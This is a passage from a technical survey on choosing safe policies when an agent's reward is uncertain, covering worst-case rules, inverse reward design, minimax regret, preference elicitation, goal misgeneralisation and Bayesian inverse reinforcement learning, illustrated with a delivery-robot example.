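3. Multiply each weight by a factor below 1. The further the policy is ahead of the demonstrator on that feature, the smaller the factor.
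4. Rescale the weights to sum to 1 and return to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, mix all the policies found, with equal probability.

Step 3 moves weight towards the features on which the latest policy did badly, so those features count for more in choosing the next policy. The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of features, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows slightly faster than the number of features.

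The demonstrator in the earlier example picks A eight times in ten and B by mistake the other two times. If the designer knows that parcels are good and crossings bad, always choosing A delivers 0.2 more parcels per decision and makes 0.2 fewer crossings. Since the weights sum to 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.2. If the designer doesn't know whether crossings are bad, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative, so that the adversary can choose the sign. Making fewer crossings than the demonstrator is then a loss if crossings are good, and making more is a loss if they are bad. The only safe policy in training copies the demonstrator exactly, including the mistakes. Syed and Schapire show that doubling all the features always reduces v* to zero.

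The algorithm was tested in a driving simulator with a three-lane road and features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One demonstrator drove fast and was indifferent to collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
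| Multiplicative weights | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Multiplicative weights | medium | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights, no demonstrator | medium | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the benchmark is zero, so the algorithm maximises the worst-case return itself. It found a policy that drives as fast as it can without risking a collision. The bad demonstrator led to the same results, which suggests that the improvement came from the signs rather than the demonstrations. An observer who assumed that driver's choices reflected their preferences would have inferred that the driver liked collisions. The method doesn't require the demonstrator's behaviour to be optimal, or even sensible, under the weights it considers, but the guarantee fails if the designer gets a sign wrong.

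### Staying off unknown ground

*Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) uses the demonstrations to limit which rewards the adversary can choose. The feasible set contains all reward weights between −1 and 1 under which the demonstrator's return is within ε of the best possible. The demonstrations can come from several demonstrators, even in different environments, because a reward has to fit all of them. The deployment environment can also differ, as long as it has the same features.

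Their introductory example has two routes and two rewards. The demonstrator takes the top route, which earns 100 under the first reward and 70 under the second. The bottom route earns 90 under both. With ε at 25, both rewards fit, since the demonstrator falls only 20 short of the best return under the second. A learner that must match the demonstrator's return under every reward takes the top route, while the maximin policy takes the bottom one, which guarantees 90. The maximin policy can depart from the demonstration because ε allows for a mistaken demonstrator. If ε were zero, only the first reward would fit, and the maximin policy would take the top route.

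The same allowance makes the delivery robot do nothing. If the demonstrator may have fallen short by up to 0.5, a parcel could be worth as little as −0.5, so A's guarantee drops from 0 to −0.5. N still guarantees 0, so the two are no longer tied and the robot delivers no parcels.

Huang and colleagues give an exact algorithm that runs in polynomial time and a simpler one for practical use. In each round of the simpler algorithm, the agent finds the best policy for the sum of all rewards chosen so far plus some random noise. The adversary chooses the reward that fits the data but is worst for the sum of the policies so far, again with noise. The final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. Its shortfall from the true maximin return shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, but the proven bound is loose. With five features, guaranteeing a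 shortfall below 1 with 90 per cent confidence takes about 100,000 rounds under this bound.

In the first experiment, the demonstrator crossed a 10-by-10 grid with four types of terrain, and the learner had to cross a 50-by-50 grid with five. The maximin policy avoided the fifth type completely and used the other four in much the same proportions as the demonstrator. A comparison policy, computed with a random reward for the fifth type, did cross it. The second experiment used a cart that has to balance a pole, with a blue block to the left of the centre and a yellow one to the right. After seeing a demonstrator who avoided the blue block, the learner stayed in a narrow range between the two blocks. When it was also shown a second demonstrator, who moved to the right when only the yellow block was present, the learner extended its range to the right.

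The pole experiment is more informative than the grid experiment because it shows that extra evidence makes the rule less cautious. The grid result follows almost directly from the set-up. No demonstration constrains the weight of the fifth terrain, so the adversary sets it to −1. The policy would have avoided that terrain just as completely if it had been the most valuable on the map.

Inverse reward design applies the same caution to rewards that people write by hand. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, in the environment the designer had in mind. Their model gives a written reward w̃ the probability

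P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β · w* · φ̃)

where w* is the true reward, φ̃ lists the feature totals that an agent would collect in training by following w̃, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. By Bayes' rule, the robot then forms a probability distribution over true rewards. Exact calculation is impractical, because the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1 requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written. One of their approximations treats the written reward as β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces and applies maximum-entropy IRL.

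The test environment, Lavaland, is a grid where the designer wants a robot to reach a target and prefers dirt to grass. The training map is 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test map also contains 5 per cent lava, which the designer forgot. Every weight on lava produces the same behaviour in training, so the robot remains uncertain about lava's value. It then samples reward functions from its distribution and plans for the worst of them.

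The experiment had four versions. In the simplest, the robot had a separate feature for lava. In another, two sensors agreed in training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The two harder versions had no lava feature, only 50 numbers describing each cell. In one of these, the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 samples of the known terrain, and in the other the robot first classified each cell as dirt, grass or target. The experiment measured only the share of runs in which the robot touched lava, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. Robots that used inverse reward design touched lava less often than robots that maximized the reward as written. All methods did much worse with the classifier, which sometimes labelled lava as the target.

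Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared two ways of planning for the worst case. One finds the single sampled reward that is worst for the whole path, and the other takes the worst sampled reward separately at each step. The step-by-step method is more pessimistic, as the lawn-mending route showed, but it avoided lava much more reliably. They suspect that its extra pessimism made up for the poor approximation that sampling gave. The whole-path method works only if one sampled reward captures the worst case for every type of terrain at once, whereas the step-by-step method needs only one suitable sample per type.

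### What counts as zero

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that planning for the worst case may give poor results without a reference point, because a maximin policy depends on where zero is set, which is usually arbitrary. They consider three reference points: staying in the initial state, the average features in training, and a quantity that reflects all the available paths. For the robot, the first corresponds to N and the second to A. The third is log Σ exp(return), summed over all options, and is close to the best available return.

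The table gives each option's lowest value over the feasible set after subtracting the reference. Including C as a reference shows how much the choice can change.

| Reference | A | N | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, doing nothing | 0 | 0 | −3 | A or N |
| A, the demonstrated option | 0 | −1 | −3 | A |
| C | −4 | −5 | 0 | C |
| log Σ exp(return) | −4.02 | −5.02 | −3.72 | C |

The reference option always scores 0. Another option can match it only by being at least as good under every fitting reward, and none can score higher, because the feasible set includes the zero reward. The choice of reference therefore largely determines the behaviour. The last row, which assumes that the robot must pick a single option, gives nearly the same numbers as the exploitabilities, with the sign reversed.

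In Lavaland, the average features from training worked best as a reference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, since the test map usually still had a path like those seen in training. They expect the right choice of reference to depend on the situation.

A reference matters even more in longer tasks because of potential shaping, which changes every policy's return by −Φ(s₀). If the feasible set includes all possible potentials, every policy's worst-case return is minus infinity, and the rule can't rank them. Subtracting the return of a baseline policy cancels Φ(s₀) as long as the transitions stay the same. When they change, shaping no longer cancels, but the rule can still select the baseline policy, because its difference from itself is always zero. In the hall with two rooms, after the wall has moved, going left can look arbitrarily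 worse than going right, depending on the potential of room L. With the demonstrated action as the baseline, the agent keeps going right, which is correct under the true reward.

Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, study the same comparison for uncertain transitions. They look for the policy π that maximises

min over ξ of [ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(πB, ξ)]

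where ξ is a possible set of transitions, ρ is the return and πB is the baseline, such as a company's current policy. The baseline itself scores 0, so the solution is never worse than the baseline if the true transitions are in the set. With rewards in place of transitions, this is the policy with the largest safety margin.

Both returns in the formula must use the same ξ. A common test instead requires the new policy's lowest return to exceed the baseline's highest. In one of Petrik and colleagues' examples, the two policies share an uncertain stage worth either +10 or −10. The new policy always earns 1 more than the baseline, but it fails the test because its lowest return is −9 and the baseline's highest is +10. In deployment, A fails this test even against itself, because its return can be anything from 0 to 1.

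A mixture of actions can also guarantee an improvement over the baseline when no single action can. In another of their examples, one action improves on the baseline by 1 under the first set of transitions and by 0 under the second, while another improves on it by 0 under the first and by 1 under the second. Choosing between them by coin toss gives an average improvement of 0.5 under either set.

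With uncertain transitions, this problem is NP-hard even if the uncertainty is rectangular, so Petrik and colleagues use an approximation that treats the effects of the baseline's own actions as known. In a simulation of customers using a website, the approximation improved on the baseline more than the other methods did when data were scarce. A policy that trusted the estimated model could do much worse than the baseline. The approximation also did best in most tests of a battery that buys and sells electricity. With uncertain rewards, a learner needs no approximation, because the difference between two returns is still linear in the reward. The earlier linear programme works once d(s,a) − dE(s,a) replaces d(s,a) in its first constraint, where dE is the baseline's occupancy measure in deployment.

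### When caution becomes inaction

The usual objection to the worst-case rule is that it leads to imitation or to doing nothing. If C delivered a hundred parcels for its three crossings, the robot would still refuse it, because the feasible set includes (0, −1), where parcels are worthless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. The problem gets worse as an environment contains more unfamiliar things, since any of them could be harmful.

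Inaction is sometimes right. A robot that meets lava for the first time, for example, loses little by walking round it. But this only holds where the fallback is safe. Stopping on a motorway because the car doesn't recognise an object is dangerous, and a designer who sets the zero point at "stopped" wrongly assumes that stopping is harmless.

A better reply is that the caution comes mostly from the size of the feasible set. The policy that learned from the bad driver didn't copy the collisions, because the designer had fixed the signs of the weights. The robot refuses a hundred parcels only because parcels might be worth nothing. If the designer specifies that a parcel is worth at least 0.1, C is worth at least 6.9 more than A under every remaining reward, and the robot takes C. Designers can often state such constraints easily, and doing so requires much less knowledge than specifying a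 full reward function.

More demonstrations also help, if they show how strong the preferences are. A designer could apply the confidence regions of Wiesemann and colleagues to the softmax demonstrator who chose A 70 per cent of the time, B 10 per cent and N 20 per cent. After a hundred choices, a 95 per cent interval for C's advantage over A runs from roughly −3.4 to 1.7, so a robot with A as its baseline stays with A. If C is better, enough choices will move the whole interval above zero, and the robot will switch to C.

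Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will have to ask their designers about such cases. The delivery robot needs to ask only whether the harm from a crossing is greater than a third of a parcel's value. If it is, A is better than C under every remaining reward function. If not, C is at least as good as A under all of them, and the robot can choose C without risking a worse result than the demonstrated option.

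## Minimax regret

The worst-case rule can lead to inaction because it leaves out missed gains. Minimax regret includes them. It picks the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest, so it allows some risk of damage when caution could lead to a greater loss.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, define the rule in three stages. The first two are the regret of a policy under one reward and its maximum regret over the feasible set F, which is its exploitability. The third finds the policy that makes this maximum as small as possible:

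Minimax regret = min over all policies π of [max over r in F of Regret(π, r)]

A policy's witness reward is the fitting reward under which its regret is largest. If the minimax regret is 2, no policy can beat the chosen one by more than 2, whichever fitting reward is true.

The rule needs no reference point. Each regret compares two returns under the same reward, so anything that a reward adds to every policy's return cancels. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe a planner who must decide how much electricity generation to build without knowing whether British homes will switch to hydrogen heating. The cost of hydrogen infrastructure is the same whatever the planner builds, so it cancels from every regret, but it would strongly influence a worst-case rule. In a simulation with two equally likely scenarios, three options and random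 costs between 0 and 1, minimax regret led to an average cost of 0.329, against 0.343 for the worst-case rule.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, although they make the same choice only in special cases. For example, they agree when the best available return is the same under every fitting reward, because subtracting it then does not affect the choice.

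Potential shaping also cancels, but only while the transitions stay the same. In the hall with two rooms, suppose the learner knows the whole reward except the potential of L, which could be anywhere from −10 to 10. After the wall moves, going left is worth between −9 and 9, and going right is worth 1. The largest regret is 10 for left and 8 for right, so an agent that must pick one action goes right. An agent that may randomise goes left 44 per cent of the time, although going left earns nothing under the true reward.

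### The robot's mixture

If the delivery robot has to pick a single option, it picks C, with an exploitability of 3. It can do better by randomising. Suppose it picks C with probability p and A otherwise, leaving out N because N never beats A. Its regret is then

- 3p under (0, −1),
- 2p under (1, −1),
- 4(1 − p) under (1, 1),
- 0 under (0, 0).

The first and third are equal at p = 4/7, where both are 12/7 (about 1.71). Any other p makes one of them larger, so 12/7 is the minimax regret, and both (0, −1) and (1, 1) are witness rewards.

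The safety margin of this mixture is −12/7, because under (0, −1) it earns 12/7 less on average than the demonstrated option. As with the worst-case rule's mixtures, a designer whose robot acts only once may not find an average reassuring.

Under minimax regret, the robot's choice depends on the size of the missed gain. If C delivered a hundred parcels for its three crossings, the robot would choose it with probability 34/35, and the exploitability would be 2.9. The robot would still have a small chance of choosing A because the feasible set includes (0, −1), where parcels are worth nothing.

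### Finding the policy

When a designer can list the corners of the feasible set, a linear programme finds the minimax-regret policy. It has the same form as the one for the worst-case rule:

minimise δ

subject to (best return under r) − Σ d(s,a) · r(s,a) ≤ δ for every corner r of F

together with the earlier constraints that make d the occupancy measure of some policy.

The feasible set usually has too many corners to list. If each of 50 rewards has its own upper and lower limit, there are 2⁵⁰ corners, about a million billion. The worst-case rule can avoid listing them because the lowest return of a fixed policy is the minimum of a linear function. But the largest regret is the maximum of a convex function, which can have separate peaks at many corners, so a search that reaches one peak may miss a higher one.

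Working backwards one step at a time doesn't help either, because it would let the adversary use a different reward at each step, as Regan and Boutilier point out. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026), which concerns medical treatment plans that adapt as a patient's condition changes, rejects minimax regret for a similar reason. The regret of one plan depends on the value of every other plan, so the calculation can't be split into stages.

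Regan and Boutilier instead use constraint generation, which builds up a short list of the rewards that matter:

1. Start with any short list of fitting rewards and the best return under each.
2. Solve the linear programme for the rewards on the list.
3. Search the whole feasible set for the witness reward of the resulting policy.
4. If the policy's regret under the witness is no larger than its largest regret on the list, stop. Otherwise add the witness to the list and return to step 2.

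Starting from the reward (1, −1), the robot needs three rounds:

| Round | Reward added to the list | Probability of C | Largest regret on the list | Exploitability | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 4 | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 | (0, −1) |
| 3 | (0, −1) | 4/7 | 12/7 | 12/7 | already listed |

In each round, the minimax regret lies between the largest regret on the list and the lowest exploitability found so far. A designer can therefore stop early and still know how far the policy might be from the best one. On random problems with ten states and five actions, Regan and Boutilier found that the gap between these bounds shrank very quickly in the first rounds.

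Step 3 takes most of the time. Regan and Boutilier write it as a mixed-integer programme with a yes-or-no variable for each state and action, which is practical only for small problems. Allowing those variables to take fractional values makes the search much faster, and the error in the minimax regret was well under 10 per cent on average. But the faster search can miss the true witness and therefore understate how exploitable a policy is.

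A designer who rules out randomising can face a computationally hard problem even with a short list. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding the best deterministic policy without memory is NP-hard for a finite list of environments that may differ in both rewards and transitions. In the proof, each state stands for a variable in a logical formula, and the agent's action there makes the variable true or false. Each environment stands for one clause and gives a reward of 1 if the agent's choices satisfy it. A policy with zero regret in every environment would satisfy the whole formula, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is known to be NP-hard.

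The exact algorithm discards whole groups of policies once it can show that none of them beats the best policy found so far. Within five minutes on a laptop, it found a policy and proved it optimal in 9 of 13 test problems, compared with 3 for an earlier exact method.

### Which question to ask next

A designer rarely has to settle for the first feasible set, because a system can ask questions to shrink it. The questions can stop once the minimax regret falls below a loss that the designer can accept, because further answers can't improve the policy by more than that amount.

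Regan and Boutilier study questions of the form "is r(s,a) at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the remaining range. Either answer halves the range. People find it hard to put numbers on rewards, so the system can rephrase the question as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. Regan and Boutilier compare two ways of choosing the state and action to ask about:

- Halve the largest gap: ask about the reward with the widest remaining range.
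- Current solution: multiply each range by how often the minimax-regret policy visits that state and action, or by how often the best policy for the witness reward does, and ask about the largest result.

The second method skips rewards that neither policy would collect, since knowing them better wouldn't reduce the regret.

With both methods, the delivery robot would ask about crossings first, because the value of a crossing has the wider range and C involves more crossings than parcels. If the designer says b is at least 0, C is the best option under every remaining reward and the minimax regret falls from 1.71 to 0. If the designer says b is below 0, the minimax regret falls to 0.75. Asking whether a parcel is worth at least 0.5 would be much less useful, because the minimax regret would still be 1.54 after a yes and 1.2 after a no.

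Regan and Boutilier first tested the methods on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. With the current-solution method, the system found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, or two per reward. The policy was nearly optimal after fewer than 50, but proving this took more questions. At that point, the remaining ranges still added up to 67.8 per cent of their original length. Halving the largest gap reduced the total to 15.6 per cent but lowered regret more slowly, because some of its questions were about rewards that made no difference to the policy.

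After the first few questions, the minimax-regret system's policies also had higher guaranteed returns than those of systems built on the worst-case rule, even though those systems maximised the guarantee directly. The minimax-regret system asked better questions, which removed more of the harmful uncertainty.

The second test used a data centre that divides three units of computing resources between two servers as demand changes. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12 per cent of the problem's 900 combinations of state and action. With the worst-case rule, the same way of choosing questions covered 68 per cent.

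In both tests, a program that knew the true reward answered every question correctly. People make mistakes, and one wrong answer can remove the true reward from the feasible set, and then the guarantee no longer holds. Regan and Boutilier leave noisy answers to later work.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, raise two further objections. Minimax regret gives no advance limit on the number of questions, and low regret in one setting may not carry over to another. Suppose the robot's designer has said that crossings do no harm, so C has zero regret. If a later environment also offers three parcels without any crossings, C could again fall short by 1.

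Zilberstein and colleagues wanted values that hospitals could reuse as the available transplant policies changed, so they set out to learn the weights themselves, which took about 40 questions per participant. They also show that low regret requires accurate weights when the options include every possible direction of the weights, each scaled to length 1. The maximum regret of a guess is then half the square of its largest distance from any weights that fit the data. With only a few options, a guess can have low regret even if it is inaccurate.

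Sometimes the true reward becomes known only just before the system acts. Lutz and colleagues study cases where engineers must prepare and approve policies in advance but can pick among them once they know the true environment. In six kinds of test problem, adding a second policy reduced regret the most, and in two of them it removed all regret. If the designer reveals the true reward before the delivery robot sets off, having both A and C ready also brings the regret to zero.

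### Options that the robot never takes

Adding M, the option of mending the lawn, makes a robot that must pick a single option switch from C to A. The switch is odd because C still beats each of the other options when only the two are available. Its largest regret is 3 against A's 4, and 5 against M's 7.

The effect persists when the robot can randomise. If the true reward is (0, −1), the robot could now earn 2 by mending the lawn, so its regret under that reward rises from 3p to 2 + 3p. This equals 4(1 − p) at p = 2/7. The probability of C halves and the exploitability rises from 12/7 to 20/7, but the best mixture still gives M no probability. Moving one percentage point from A to M would cut the regret under (0, −1) by 0.02 and raise it under (1, 1) by 0.03. No change in the probability of C could then bring both regrets below 20/7.

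The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to such reversals in 1954. His whole argument, quoted in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), is little more than a feeling that an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others. Ken Binmore has since agreed with him, while the economist Amartya Sen has argued that a choice can reasonably depend on its context. *Econometrics For Decision Making* agrees with Sen. It points out that when minimax regret gives a single answer, no other option is at least as good in every state and better in some, so the reversals don't lead the rule to pick an option that is plainly worse than another.

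Anderson and Zachary worry that if a planner uses minimax regret to choose among projects from several firms, a firm can change the winner by submitting a proposal it doesn't expect to win. In the robot's case, a contractor could keep the robot off the lawn by offering a mending service.

An option can do this only if it is the sole best one in some state, as M is. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that minimax regret is therefore immune to the decoy effect, in which shoppers switch between two products after a shop adds a third that is plainly worse than one of them. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) keeps the same condition in its version of minimax regret.

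Whether the dependence is a fault depends on what the designer cares about. A designer who will later compare the robot's results with the best possible ones has reason to take M into account, because M increases what the robot might miss. But the dependence makes testing harder, because a robot given a new tool may behave differently in tasks that engineers have already tested, even if it never uses the tool.

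### Learning from demonstrations with minimax regret

Large problems rule out exact methods, because both the policy and the reward may be neural networks. Zhou and Li (2023), in *PAGAR*, handle such problems with a contest between two policies. The candidate rewards are all those under which the demonstrations score well enough, by a threshold that the designer sets. The "protagonist" is the policy that the designer will use, and the "antagonist" stands in for the best policy under the current reward. Training repeats three steps:

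1. Train the antagonist to earn as much as possible under the current reward.
2. Train the protagonist under the same reward, using the experience of both policies.
3. Adjust the reward to widen the antagonist's lead, with a penalty if the demonstrations no longer score well enough.

One of their examples is small enough to solve exactly. The task is to visit each of two states with probability at least one half within five steps. To succeed, the agent must choose a particular first action between 50 and 70 per cent of the time. Each candidate reward is a weighted average of a reward for visiting one state and a reward for visiting the other. Maximum-entropy IRL puts all the weight on one state, and the best policy for that reward reaches the other less than a quarter of the time. With a loose enough threshold, minimax regret takes rewards for both states into account and finds a mixture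 that accomplishes the task.

Zhou and Li also prove when the method works for tasks that a policy either accomplishes or fails. They call a reward aligned with the task if every policy with a high enough return succeeds and every policy with a low enough return fails. Returns in between can go either way. The minimax-regret policy is certain to succeed if three conditions hold:

- The candidates include at least one aligned reward.
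- Under the aligned rewards, the range of returns that ensures success and the range that ensures failure are both narrow compared with the gap between them.
- Some policy has a regret, under every candidate reward, that is smaller than the narrowest range that ensures success.

The theorem depends mostly on its last condition. The minimax-regret policy's worst regret is no larger than that of the policy in this condition, so under an aligned reward it must also fall within the successful range. A weaker version guarantees only that the minimax-regret policy avoids the failing range. It requires that some policy succeed under the aligned rewards and have a regret under the misaligned ones below the smallest gap between success and failure.

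A designer can't check these conditions without knowing which rewards are aligned. The conditions can also be hard to meet. In the delivery robot's case, every policy has a regret of at least 12/7 under some fitting reward, so the guarantee of success could apply only if the robot could fall more than 12/7 short of the best return and still do its job.

*Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) extends the theory to tasks without a simple pass or fail. Here, a task ranks policies and marks some as acceptable. A reward is aligned if every acceptable policy earns more under it than every unacceptable one. Each aligned reward has two thresholds. Any policy earning more than the lower threshold is acceptable, and any policy earning more than the upper one also ranks higher in the task than those below that threshold.

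Zhou and Li prove conditions under which the minimax-regret policy is guaranteed to reach the lower or the upper threshold under every aligned candidate. Both guarantees require the gap between the upper threshold and the best return to be small relative to the gap between the two thresholds. Both also require a policy that stays close to the demonstrations and has low regret under the candidate rewards, and the regret must be lower for the upper threshold. Zhou and Li expect the first condition to hold most easily for tasks with a clear outcome, such as reaching a target while avoiding obstacles. They consider it reasonable to assume that the demonstrator's own policy meets the second.

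The experiments in the two papers largely overlap. In one maze, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a target while seeing only a small area in front of it. The method reached high returns with less training than GAIL and VAIL, two standard imitation learning methods. Its advantage over VAIL was greater with one demonstration than with ten. In another test, the demonstrations came from a simple maze, while the learner trained in mazes with more walls or with four rooms. The method again did better than the standard methods, and this result is the most relevant evidence about a change of environment.

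Results on simulated walking robots were less decisive. In the 2024 paper, the method usually reached the same performance as the comparison method, sometimes in far fewer rounds. When the learner could use only recorded data, adding minimax regret to an existing method raised the average score on a running robot from 80.8 to 92.9. But the original method's scores varied by 17.6 either way over four runs, so the gain could be due to chance. Scores rose on two other robots and were unchanged on a fourth.

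These tests show that training against many rewards can produce better policies than training against one, but they don't measure exploitability. The theorems also assume that each search finds the true optimum. If the antagonist's search falls short, the protagonist may appear to have low regret only because the antagonist is weak.

### When the environment is what varies

Minimax regret can also help when the designer knows the reward but can't foresee where the agent will act. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. For example, a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner can learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese.

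Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of mazes. Let returns lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training mazes where the two goals call for different behaviour. A mouse that always goes to the corner can lose at most α on average. So if α is no larger than ε, training that stops within ε of the best average return may produce a mouse with the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy can do badly in deployment, where the cheese is outside the corner in most mazes.

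Under minimax regret, an adversary chooses the mazes. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary picks mazes where this loses the most reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimax regret is also within ε of the best return in deployment, for any mix of mazes.

This guarantee is much stronger than any the delivery robot can get, because the mouse can see which maze it is in. One policy can therefore act optimally in all the mazes, and the minimax regret is zero. The robot's minimax regret is 12/7 because it can't see which reward is the true one. If the mouse can see only part of the maze, the bound weakens by the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve.

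The experiments used three kinds of maze. In the first two, the cheese was usually in the corner or on a dish. In the third, the mouse used keys to open chests. Keys were scarce in most training mazes but plentiful in deployment, so a mouse that had learned to value keys for themselves wasted time collecting them. The share of training mazes that separated the two goals ranged from 0.001 to 10 per cent, and was zero in some runs.

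Ordinary training learned the right goal only when that share was about 10 per cent in the corner and key mazes, or 1 per cent in the dish mazes. In the corner mazes, every regret-based method succeeded at 1 per cent, and some succeeded at lower shares. The most capable method replayed mazes with high regret and edited them to make new ones. When it was also given the best possible return in each maze, it learned the right goal in all three settings at every share above zero. It could succeed even at zero if its edits could move the cheese away from the corner.

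In practice, a learner usually has to estimate the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the highest return the agent had ever achieved in the same maze. This worked badly with the keys and chests, because the agent rarely did well by chance in mazes with few chests, so the estimates understated how much it could still improve there. The adversary therefore neglected these mazes, and the editing method did worse than ordinary training. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose a new estimate that is better at finding difficult environments. Combined with a new way of generating environments, it consistently outperformed existing methods, especially in large environments. They aimed to improve performance in new environments generally, not specifically to prevent goal misgeneralisation.

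Better estimates can't make up for a wrong reward. The guarantee assumes that the training reward is correct even in the rare mazes the adversary seeks out, but designers are most likely to make mistakes in unusual cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the goal as uncertain in such cases. The adversary would then choose the reward as well as the maze, and zero regret might no longer be possible.

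## The average reward

Minimax regret guards against the worst case among the rewards that fit the data, however implausible that case is. A designer who can say how plausible each of these rewards is can instead judge a policy by its average regret, weighted by plausibility. The policy with the lowest average regret is optimal for the weighted average of the rewards. An ordinary planner can therefore find it, but choosing the weights is difficult.

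### Bayesian IRL

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, obtain the weights from Bayes' rule. They start with a prior P(r), a probability distribution over rewards that expresses what the designer believes before seeing any demonstrations. They then assume a Boltzmann demonstrator, which gives each recorded choice a softmax probability under each reward. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, the distribution over rewards after seeing the demonstrations:

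P(r | demonstrations) ∝ P(r) · Π [exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/λ)]

The product is over the recorded states and actions, the sum is over all actions a′, and Q gives the optimal action values under r. The formula leaves out the probabilities of the demonstrator's transitions because they don't depend on the reward and therefore cancel, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes.

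The prior can include what the designer knows about the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior between two limits for a designer who knows nothing about them, and a Gaussian or Laplace prior if most states probably have rewards near zero. For a task with a few valuable goals, they suggest a prior that favours rewards near the two extremes. In simulated adventure games, where an agent looks for treasure and avoids guards, they used a prior that links the rewards of similar situations. They recovered the rewards significantly better with this prior than with a uniform or Gaussian one.

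A designer who needs a single reward can take the posterior mean, which minimises the expected squared error, the median, which minimises the expected absolute error, or the most probable reward. If the demonstrator is optimal and the learner knows the whole policy, the most probable reward under a Laplace prior is the same one that Ng and Russell's maximum-margin programme finds. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean because the posterior usually has several peaks, and the highest one may not be representative.

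The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports an objection by Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim to using the average reward. The posterior gives some weight to rewards under which the demonstrated behaviour is not optimal, so the best behaviour for the average reward may contradict the demonstrations. Choi and Kim therefore use the most probable reward. The problem doesn't arise for the delivery robot, whose demonstrator is exactly optimal. The robot's feasible set is convex, so the average of the rewards in it also makes the demonstrated option optimal.

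Computing the mean exactly is impractical, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate it from samples. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, proposes random moves between neighbouring points on a grid of possible rewards and accepts or rejects each one so that, in the long run, it visits rewards in proportion to their posterior probability. It keeps track of the best policy for the current reward and replans only when a move makes that policy suboptimal. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) still lists this repeated planning as one of the main obstacles to using the method on large problems.

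Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. They used two simulated demonstrators, one that had not quite finished learning its task and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The posterior mean was much closer to the true reward than the output of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policies lost much less return. But the learner acted in the same environment as the demonstrator, and Ramachandran and Amir left open how well the method would work under different transitions.

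More demonstrations don't remove the influence of the prior. Two rewards that differ only by potential shaping give every demonstration the same probability, so their relative weights are the same in the posterior as in the prior. Yet such rewards can have different optimal policies once the transitions change.

### Why the average reward minimises average regret

Let E denote an average over the fitting rewards, with any fixed weights that sum to one. The average regret of a policy π is

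E[Regret(π, r)] = E[max over π′ of J(π′, r)] − E[J(π, r)]

The first term is the average of the best achievable returns. It doesn't depend on π, so it has no effect on which policy is best. In the second term, J(π, r) = Σ d(s,a) · r(s,a) is linear in the reward, so

E[J(π, r)] = Σ d(s,a) · E[r(s,a)] = J(π, r̄), where r̄ = E[r] is the average reward.

Minimising average regret is therefore the same as maximising the return under r̄. Ramachandran and Amir proved this for the environment of the demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, extend the result to new transitions, new discount factors and limits on what the agent may do. The same argument applies because the return is still linear in the reward after these changes. A designer can compute r̄ once and reuse it in every environment with the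 same states and actions, or the same features.

For the robot, suppose that every reward in the box with limits −1 and 1 is equally plausible at first. Once the demonstrator has picked A, the rewards in the polygon are equally plausible and the rest are ruled out. The average reward is then the polygon's centroid, its centre of mass. The polygon contains values of b from −1 to a for each a between 0 and 1, so its area is ∫(a + 1) da = 3/2. The centroid is

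ā = (2/3) ∫ a(a + 1) da = 5/9

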